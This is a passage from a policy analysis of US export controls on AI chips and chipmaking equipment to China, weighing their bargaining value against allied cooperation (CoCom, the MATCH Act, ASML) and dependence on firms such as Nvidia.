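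Washington can avoid this problem only by conceding more. Over three years, Beijing would get 1,400 units under the doubling offer in the example, compared with 600 under the fixed one. Newer chips would keep Beijing interested because they would do more for Chinese AI, but many in Washington would refuse to sell them for the same reason. An American government that feared it was running out of time would have to choose between a small offer that Beijing might ignore and a larger one that Congress might block.

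### Whether selling chips slows the switch

While he was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that leaving China would give Chinese chipmakers an advantage (Outlook India, *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit*). In April he told an interviewer that conceding the market would be a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). If he is right, the controls destroy their own bargaining value, and selling some chips now would leave Washington with more to withhold later. Nvidia would profit from such sales, but the argument does not depend on Huang's motives.

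The argument is most convincing for software. Leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes in its software and its next designs. Epoch thinks the controls could start a similar cycle at Huawei by giving it China's best developers as customers. Huawei needs their help, as DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips showed. Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

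The software seems to have improved since. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help other developers use them. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, says software was the main obstacle but that this has changed in the past 18 months. Counting back from October puts the start of the change around April 2025, when Washington blocked the H20 and Beijing urged companies to buy Chinese chips in response. The timing supports Huang, although HiSilicon also credits changes in the design of AI models, which made Nvidia's software less important.

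But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledges that Chinese AI chips are weaker than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed, so he sees complete self-sufficiency as the obvious goal. In January, when Washington opened the H200 to licensing, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026) predicted that domestic chip development would continue to accelerate even if Chinese companies bought the H200.

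Later events fit this view better than Huang's. Beijing held back most H200 imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. McGuire had explained China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get something better. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, but Beijing still restricted it. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but a simpler explanation is that it does not want its companies to depend on Nvidia again. If so, US permission to sell the chips cannot keep those companies dependent.

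Sales may still have slowed the switch. Beijing restricted the H200 after Washington had cut off the A100 and then the H20, so it had good reason to doubt that any new supply would last. If the United States had sold to China without interruption since 2022, Chinese officials might have found it harder to persuade companies to use Huawei's software. Washington can no longer test this, and a few months of sales would not restore Beijing's confidence in American supply.

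Nvidia sales would also have little immediate effect on how many AI chips China makes. Xu claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but admits that Huawei cannot meet demand even there. A company that already sells everything it can make would not cut production because Nvidia had returned. Competition might force Huawei to lower its prices, leaving less money for expansion, and it might lose the demanding customers who help improve its software. Sales might therefore slow China's progress in software, but its chip output would still depend mainly on memory and chipmaking equipment.

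### Data that would settle the rate

Estimates of Chinese output rest largely on company roadmaps, industry rumors and models of memory supply. Better answers would require figures that few outsiders have:

- The compute available to Chinese developers each year, in a common unit, with separate totals for domestic, imported, rented and diverted chips
- The number of working memory stacks that CXMT delivers, not just the wafers it starts
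- The number of working AI dies that SMIC makes, not counting those left over from TSMC
- The price of doing the same job on a rented Nvidia chip and on a rented Ascend
- Orders for Chinese chips from companies that received H200s and from similar companies that did not

The rental prices would come closest to measuring bargaining value. If Chinese companies pay much more to do a job on Nvidia's chips than on the alternative, the controls still deny them something they want. If that difference shrinks, it would suggest that they no longer mind using the alternative. Prices would still be an imperfect measure, because Beijing may value independence more than its companies do.

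Comparing companies' chip orders would test Huang's argument. Republic World reports that several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If they then cut back on Huawei's chips while similar companies did not, sales probably do slow the switch. Researchers would have to account for the fact that the companies that most wanted Nvidia's chips may also have been the best at getting them.

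The US government may soon know more about rented computing capacity, because under the November rule exporters are supposed to obtain and keep records showing whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners. The government already has license applications for direct sales, but it cannot tell from approvals how many chips arrived.

The most useful evidence in 2027 will be Huawei's production after the foreign memory runs out. If output keeps rising without a surge in smuggling, Chinese suppliers will have overcome their main bottleneck sooner than Epoch expects, and an offer of older chips such as the H200 will soon have little bargaining value. If output stalls, Beijing will have more reason to bargain, and Washington will have more time to decide what to ask for.

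## Dependence on allied governments

Controls on chipmaking equipment may keep their bargaining value longer than controls on AI chips, but the United States cannot trade them away on its own. It needs other governments' help to keep the controls in place, and some of those governments would have to agree before China could buy the machines. The United States faced the same problem during the 45 years it ran CoCom.

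### Where the supply chain runs

Semiconductor factories print circuits with lithography scanners, which project a pattern onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest line a scanner can print in one pass is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that engineers struggle to push below about 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their finest line is about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can print lines of about 12 nanometers. A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by printing the same layer several times with a slight offset, but each extra pass takes time and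 adds errors.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and the main maker of advanced DUV ones. It relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in making machines that deposit and etch material, and Japanese companies also supply many of the chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

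The United States applies its export controls in these countries through the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. American export law already covered goods leaving the United States and foreign goods with enough American parts. The rule adds foreign goods made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, for example, TSMC needs a Commerce Department license to send the chip to China because its factory is full of American machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls by the Dartmouth political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, cites the trade specialist Emily Kilcrease, who observes that almost every semiconductor depends on some American tool or design software.

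In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, reads the new text as covering any machine made in a plant that contains a single American chip. On that reading, the rule covers nearly everything ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. But the Bureau exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries and left them to run their own controls.

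Controls on finished AI chips depend less on allies. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and Washington needed no foreign government's approval to open the H200 to licensing in January. Allies matter more for enforcement, since smuggled chips often pass through third countries. Memory is an intermediate case. Lind and Mastanduno point out that South Korea has no such controls of its own, but its companies follow the American ones. The Biden administration gave SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their own factories in China with restricted technology below the most advanced level. Lind and Mastanduno interpret the waivers as putting the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

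Equipment is harder to control because a production line needs every kind of machine, and some kinds are made in several countries. If the American company Lam Research cannot sell an etching tool to a Chinese factory, Japan's Tokyo Electron may be able to, so a single ally can undermine the American control. Etching tools cannot replace a scanner, however, and the Netherlands can maintain the ban on EUV scanners almost by itself. This also limits what Washington could offer, because even if it lifted all its own restrictions on equipment, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could not buy an EUV scanner without a Dutch license.

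### CoCom, the closer precedent

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It never became a treaty. The members called it a gentlemen's agreement because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against trade with the Soviet bloc. They met in Paris to agree on lists of forbidden goods, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

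A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception by showing that the item was no longer militarily important or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year, including some for computers, according to Lind and Mastanduno. The Nixon administration, for example, let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too, and some of them stopped seeking approval.

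The best-known CoCom violation came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The equipment was probably not the only reason Soviet submarines became quieter, since the Walker spy ring had already shown Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. French officials defended those sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limits, that détente had been popular and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

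Washington could also damage the arrangement by demanding too much. When Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration blamed Moscow and banned American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that built turbines under American licenses. Margaret Thatcher said a friend had deeply wounded Britain, which was losing jobs because of the ban, and France's foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against allies. European governments told their companies to ignore Washington and honor their contracts.

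Reagan withdrew the pipeline sanctions that November, after the allies had promised little more than to study East–West trade together. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo left the Soviet Union virtually unaffected. European governments had removed any need for Moscow to make concessions to have it lifted.

Some American officials wanted to use technology controls much as supporters of a chips-for-cooperation offer would today. According to Lind and Mastanduno, State Department officials at times favored easing the controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control measures. Officials on Jimmy Carter's National Security Council had a related idea, "conditioned flexibility", which meant adjusting American controls on goods CoCom allowed, such as oil and gas exploration equipment, to influence Soviet behavior. Lind and Mastanduno cite no arms agreement that resulted from either approach.

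Companies and CoCom partners resented the use of export controls as bargaining chips. Companies said they could not sign contracts when the rules were repeatedly imposed and lifted, and the partners refused to let Washington turn the committee into a political instrument. The partners' objection was reasonable, because they had given up sales to keep military technology from the Soviet Union, not to improve an American negotiating position.

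The effect of the controls is also hard to measure. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In the 1980s the department calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from between 10 and 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six a decade later. It based this estimate on documents from a Soviet defector code-named Farewell.

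These estimates are hard to reconcile. A lead of 10 years or more in the mid-1970s should not have shrunk to five years or less by 1978, unless Mountain meant only the part of it that controls explained. Both figures also came from a department with an interest in the answer, since Mountain had a program to defend and officials in the 1980s wanted stricter enforcement. The economist Philip Hanson, whom Lind and Mastanduno consider the authority on the subject, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Lind and Mastanduno themselves put more weight on Soviet planning. Factory managers who tried out new technology risked missing their quotas, so even stolen equipment spread slowly. McGuire's and Mallaby's estimates of the American lead in AI, eight and six months respectively, have a similar weakness, because they do not show how much of the lead is due to the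 controls.

Lind and Mastanduno expect allied cooperation to be harder to secure now than during the Cold War. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Europe, while the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. CoCom's decisions also applied to all its members at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time.

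Pessimism about relying on allies fits common machines better than rare ones. Companies in several countries could make a good milling machine in 1980, but only ASML can make an EUV scanner, which is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling these scanners to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

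### Dutch and Japanese controls

The EUV ban began with American lobbying. ASML had a Chinese buyer for one of the scanners, which contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the export license lapsed. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X, uses the episode to argue that quiet pressure works better than legislation.

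Allied rules on other equipment came months after the American ones. The United States announced its controls in October 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan the following January. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better DUV scanners in September. Japan avoided naming China as the target. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", because they knew Washington could extend its own rules to ASML.

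Chinese companies used the delay, and the gaps that remained afterwards, to buy machines. They accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, Hindustan Times reports. By one estimate, they now have at least 340 DUV scanners, and more than half of them arrived after the end of 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese controls were already in effect.

SMIC uses DUV scanners to make Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield from this approach at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein says that Chinese manufacturers cannot shrink their circuits further with their current tools. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, says that European controls are effective and there is no leakage. He may be right about smuggling, but legal sales of the older scanners have done much to weaken the controls.

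The Dutch government has continued to tighten its export controls. In October 2023, the US government claimed authority over some of ASML's older DUV scanners if they contained any American content. A year later, the Dutch government updated its own rules and took over licensing for two of these models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. American and allied rules still differ on servicing. Scanners need spare parts, software updates and regular repairs, and the US government has asked ASML to stop providing them to Chinese customers, which would break the company's contracts.

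Servicing could be useful in a bargain because a supplier can stop it after delivering the machine. In this respect it is more like cloud access than a chip sale. But stopping it could help a Chinese competitor. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects that the machines would then go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company hoping to make its own scanners, which could take the machines apart and hire ASML's local staff.

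### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon decide how much discretion over export controls Washington leaves to its allies. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts complains that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". The bill he and his colleagues introduced in April would make the allies match the American restrictions.

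The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), originally worked as follows:

- Within 60 days of enactment, US officials would list the equipment and the Chinese factories to cover.
- Diplomats would press each allied supplier country to control that equipment for the whole of China and to refuse licenses for selling to the listed factories or servicing their machines.
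- After 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90, the United States would apply the controls itself to exports from any ally that had not complied. It could claim jurisdiction over the ally's machines or restrict the use of essential American components in them.
- An ally that complied later could have the American controls lifted. They would return if it weakened its own.

The bill would expire after five years.

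The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the act on April 22. The committee's text seeks a presumption of denial for sales to key factories but only a license requirement for servicing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version now heading for a vote makes a similar change. She reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the act in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the final text was not yet public.

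European governments are trying to stop a US law to restrict chip sales. On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined by video. Sefcovic said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that France's trade minister promised an unspecified response if the law hurt European companies. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share at Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials.

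The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump and Xi are also due to meet there, and Xi has his own reason to raise the bill. Beijing calls it "technological terrorism", and in September Paul Triolo told The Korea Times that Chinese officials would treat any new controls as a breach of the Busan agreement and retaliate with wider restrictions on rare earths.

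The bill would make it harder for a president to offer Beijing relief on equipment. The April text allows American controls on an ally's exports to end if the ally matches US rules, but has no provision for ending them if China changes its conduct. If Washington persuaded the Dutch to license more scanners as part of an AI deal, the text would require Washington to reimpose the controls the Dutch had relaxed. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* concludes that this bill and others like it would leave future presidents unable to trade the controls away. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicts that the controls would be almost immutable. That is an overstatement, since the law would lapse after five years, though five years is a long time in AI. The same defense package would block sales of Blackwell-class AI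 chips to China for at least 18 months, so Congress may limit the president even where he doesn't need an ally's cooperation.

The bill could also weaken the rule it relies on. Foreign companies that fear American jurisdiction have a reason to remove American parts from their products. Lind and Mastanduno blame similar restrictions for a fall in American companies' share of the world satellite market from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, although new foreign competitors probably explain some of the decline. ASML could not replace its American components quickly, but a supplier that expects the rule to be applied more widely would start looking for alternatives.

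### Defecting allies and stranded ones

An ally can weaken an American offer without leaving the coalition. If Japan licensed Tokyo Electron's etching tools freely, a promise to license Lam Research's would be worth very little to Beijing. More Dutch scanner sales, however, could make American machines that have no rival more valuable to China, because its factories would have more use for those machines. The DUV scanners already in China have made an offer of more scanners less valuable. Chinese-made substitutes also reduce the value of foreign tools, but more slowly. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter this year.

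Beijing can also bargain directly with the allies, using the same minerals it has used against the United States. It has told South Korea not to export equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. Under similar pressure, the Dutch or Japanese government might relax a control in return for minerals. Beijing would then get chipmaking machines without making any commitment to Washington on AI risk.

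Washington could make a deal without its allies. Dutch limits on scanner exports are partly meant to keep China short of AI chips. When Washington licenses H200 sales to China, Nvidia benefits from the shortage that ASML gave up revenue to create, and the US government takes 25 percent of the proceeds. Offering chips in exchange for China's cooperation would serve a better purpose than raising revenue, but the Dutch would still lose income while Washington got the credit for the concession. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, arguing that American reversals, including the one on the H200, have left partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

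An ally that expects Washington to trade away the controls has less reason to enforce them in the meantime, as CoCom's members showed when the United States made more exceptions. Washington could reassure its allies by promising never to trade the controls, but it could then no longer use them as a bargaining chip. The MATCH Act might make such a promise believable, since it would bind the president as well as the Dutch. European ministers have not welcomed the bill as a reassurance, because they want a say in the controls and it gives them a deadline instead.

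### The missiles in Europe

Some Cold War weapons also depended on allies. The United States based its Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and NATO planned to base cruise missiles there and in Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. If the West German parliament had voted against deployment in November 1983, the United States would have had no Pershing IIs in Europe to give up. The Dutch government put off its decision until 1985, and the INF Treaty was signed before any cruise missiles were deployed in the Netherlands. An ally could therefore have destroyed this bargaining chip by withdrawing its cooperation, just as it can destroy an export control.

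The host governments, however, had accepted the possibility of a trade from the start. In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 missiles and at the same time offer Moscow talks on limiting them. A treaty that removed the missiles also rid the host governments of a cause of huge protests. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 came with no offer to China, and a deal that made them pointless would not restore ASML's lost sales. The United States also owned the missiles, so Belgium could refuse to host them but could not sell them to the Soviet Union.

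The INF negotiations did depend partly on an allied government. West Germany owned 72 older Pershing IA missiles, with nuclear warheads in American custody, and the Soviet Union wanted them eliminated. The United States replied that it could not negotiate over an ally's weapons. The dispute held up the treaty until August 1987, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle its missiles once the two superpowers had scrapped their own. An American offer of advanced chipmaking equipment would need a similar decision from the Dutch government, and probably from the Japanese government too.

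## Dependence on firms

Offering AI chips would require less help from allied governments than offering chipmaking equipment, but it would depend on companies to make, sell and buy the chips. Bargaining with weapons depends less on companies. The American company Martin Marietta built the Pershing II, but the US Army owned the finished missiles. The Army did not need the manufacturer's consent when it burned the rocket motors and crushed the casings to carry out the INF Treaty.

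The US government doesn't own the AI chips whose export it controls. For a ban to work, Nvidia has to refuse forbidden orders, and resellers and cloud providers have to turn away customers who are buying for someone else. An offer to allow sales works only if Nvidia wants the sale and a Chinese company goes through with it. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), William Norris, who studies economic statecraft at Texas A&M University, says that in general states don't trade but give incentives to the firms that do.

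### From an application to a delivery

Nvidia cannot simply ship an H200 to a Chinese company that pays for it. It has to apply to the Commerce Department, which has issued licenses case by case since the spring, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The main steps are:

1. Nvidia compares the chip's performance with the thresholds in the rules. It also checks where the buyer is, where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, and whether either is on the Entity List.
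2. If the sale needs a license, Nvidia applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security and names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use.
3. The Bureau consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to respond. It can then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.
4. After an approval, the H200s travel from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff.
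5. Nvidia sends the chips on to China, where the buyer needs Beijing's permission to import them.
6. Nvidia keeps records of the sale, and the buyer has to follow the license conditions on who may use the chips.

The tariff probably has a legal purpose as well as a financial one. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on importing chips is easier to defend than a charge on exporting them to China.

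The January 2026 rule also limits quantities. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The size of the offer therefore depends on American demand for the H200. If American companies bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau, but the allowance would stop growing once those companies moved on to newer chips.

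After a sale, the government relies heavily on companies to notice and report where the chips go. In March, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The technology included servers containing Nvidia chips, Reuters reports.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China, show how little a supplier may know. In October Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's installations of its chips and "counted every one". On December 1 he told two House committees that he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).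 Both companies deny wrongdoing. After Nvidia's general counsel testified the next day, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's compliance system was probably suited to a maker of video game chips (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have got away with diverting chips even if Nvidia had done everything in its power to prevent it. That would worry Washington more than carelessness by the seller, which fines can correct, because fines do little when customers deceive a careful seller. In either case, diverted chips give Chinese companies part of what Washington would be offering Beijing. The United States did not depend on private distributors in this way to keep its Pershing II missiles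 in West Germany.

### Designing chips to fit the rules

Companies can also weaken a control legally by designing products that fall just outside it, and the H20 is the best-known example. The October 2023 rule considered both a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is that total per square millimeter. The rule covered chips with a total of 2,400 or more if their density was at least 1.6, and chips with a total between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density was at least 3.2.

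Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down its H100 to fit the export limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the limit of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 2.9, also below the limit. Richard Windsor, an industry analyst cited in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write-off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*, puts the H20's computing performance at 14 percent of the H100's.

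The rule did not limit memory or link speeds, however. The H20 kept 96 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at up to 4 terabytes per second, and links that run at 900 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). Memory speed matters because a chip running a typical model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token of an answer. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70). The standard H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, can read it about 48 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user faster than the H100, the chip Nvidia cut down to make it. The H100 would do better at training or at serving many users at once, because both tasks use its extra arithmetic units.

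After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance increased their H20 orders, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Chinese companies spent $16 billion on the chip in the first quarter. In April the US government, citing concern about Chinese supercomputers, required an export license for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speeds. It gave Nvidia no time to sell its inventory, and Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion because, as Huang explained, nobody else wanted the chip (Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025)).

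Nvidia still sells China chips that comply with the export rules. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful, compliant RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at list prices totaling more than $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The cards may not all be delivered, but the orders are worth almost 15 times as much as the more powerful licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter.

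Governments have also designed weapons around treaty limits. Germany's "pocket battleships" of the 1930s carried heavy guns on ships that were supposed to weigh no more than the 10,000 tons allowed by the Treaty of Versailles. In that case, the government that had accepted the limit was exploiting it. With AI chips, Washington sets the limit, and Nvidia's engineers work out how much useful computing a chip can provide within it. The more useful those chips are, the less Beijing would give up for access to chips above the limit.

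### What happened after Washington allowed sales

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed its block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Bessent linked the decision to the trade talks, but Beijing did not. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China, in exchange for export licenses. According to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025), Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it.

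Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, warning companies in government-related work against using Nvidia's chips, and regulators summoned Nvidia's executives to explain whether the H20 had security flaws. They were reacting partly to a suggestion by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, that Nvidia's chips could carry location trackers to prevent smuggling. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe.

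Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that official guidance would not stop Chinese technology companies from buying chips they badly needed. He turned out to be wrong. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but it sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. At 15 percent, the government's share of those later sales would have been $7.5 million. Huang said that October that Nvidia's market share in China had gone from 95 percent to zero. (IDC's figure of 55 percent for 2025 presumably includes chips that arrived before the April block.)

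The H200 followed a similar course, more slowly. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, but Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. That month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese chips for running finished models.

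ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Washington had licensed each buyer for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That left many in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking equipment.

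The number of chips shrank at almost every step. The first two figures in this table come from US licensing data and include AMD's chips, while the others cover the H200 and come from press reports that appear in CNA.

| Step | Who decides | Number of chips |
|---|---|---:|
| Exporters request licenses, December 2025 to May 2026 | Sellers and buyers | 3.4 million |
| Washington approves shipments in the same period | US Commerce Department | 879,000 |
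| Chips wait in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | Chinese government | About 600,000 |
| Beijing's possible total approvals, as of July 2026 | Chinese government | Under 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies receive chips | Chinese government and buyers | About 10,000 each |

Nvidia bore some of the cost of the delay. It took a $400 million charge for excess H200 inventory in the first half of the year, The Korea Times reports. That charge is surprisingly small compared with the Hong Kong stockpile. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion, five times the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ended October 25. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the 600,000 figure may have overestimated.

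That $2.4 billion is also the latest confirmed sales figure. It covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, and Nvidia has not said how many were H200s. On November 17, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Huang has since returned, but The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), published on December 3, does not mention shipments resuming.

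Kress did not explain the decision. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought that Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators after the scandal over Huang (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Another possible reason is that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to anyone, as Kress told CNBC, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. The US government can offer to let China buy the H200 even though Nvidia no longer sells it.

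### Permission without a sale

The H20 and H200 cases both support the claim that lifting a control allows a sale but cannot make it happen. They are weaker evidence of what would happen under a negotiated agreement, because Beijing had not promised Washington that it would accept the chips as part of a deal. If Beijing had made concessions to get H200s, it would have had more reason to let them in.

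Chinese companies wanted the chips. Burnham (2025), in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, argues that Washington got little for access to chips that China "doesn't even want". That fairly describes the government's attitude, but not the companies'. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, when Washington still banned the chip. Higher memory prices probably explain some of the increase, but the American license did not end the shortage.

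Nvidia's halt in November is better evidence that a company can block delivery of what a government has offered, since neither government had publicly ordered the halt. Washington can still influence a company informally. On the day of the halt, the chairman of Nvidia's board said the board did not intend to bring Huang back as chief executive, but within days it reinstated him at Trump's request. Trump could probably have shipments restarted in the same way, but Beijing could not count on his successor having the same influence.

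A bargain would also give Nvidia a problem that arms contractors did not have. Negotiators want to cut off supply quickly if China breaks its promises, but Nvidia has to order chips months in advance and wants to know it can sell them. It lost billions on the H20 because the ban came without warning. Faced with another reversible offer, it might ask for payment in advance or make fewer chips, and Beijing would then doubt that the full quantity would arrive.

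Iran found after January 2016 that companies may not deliver what a government has promised. The United States and the European Union lifted many of their sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but large European banks stayed away. Other American sanctions remained, Iranian business still could not pass through the US financial system, and BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion for past violations involving Iran, Sudan and Cuba. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to encourage legitimate business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run sanctions policy at the US Treasury, replied in the Wall Street Journal that the bank had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran. Iran's oil exports recovered, but the governor of its central bank complained that the country had gained almost nothing. The United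 States could say it had lifted the sanctions it promised to lift, but Iran judged the relief by what had reached its economy. China would probably judge an American offer the same way, by the number of chips delivered rather than licenses granted.

### When the company profits from the concession

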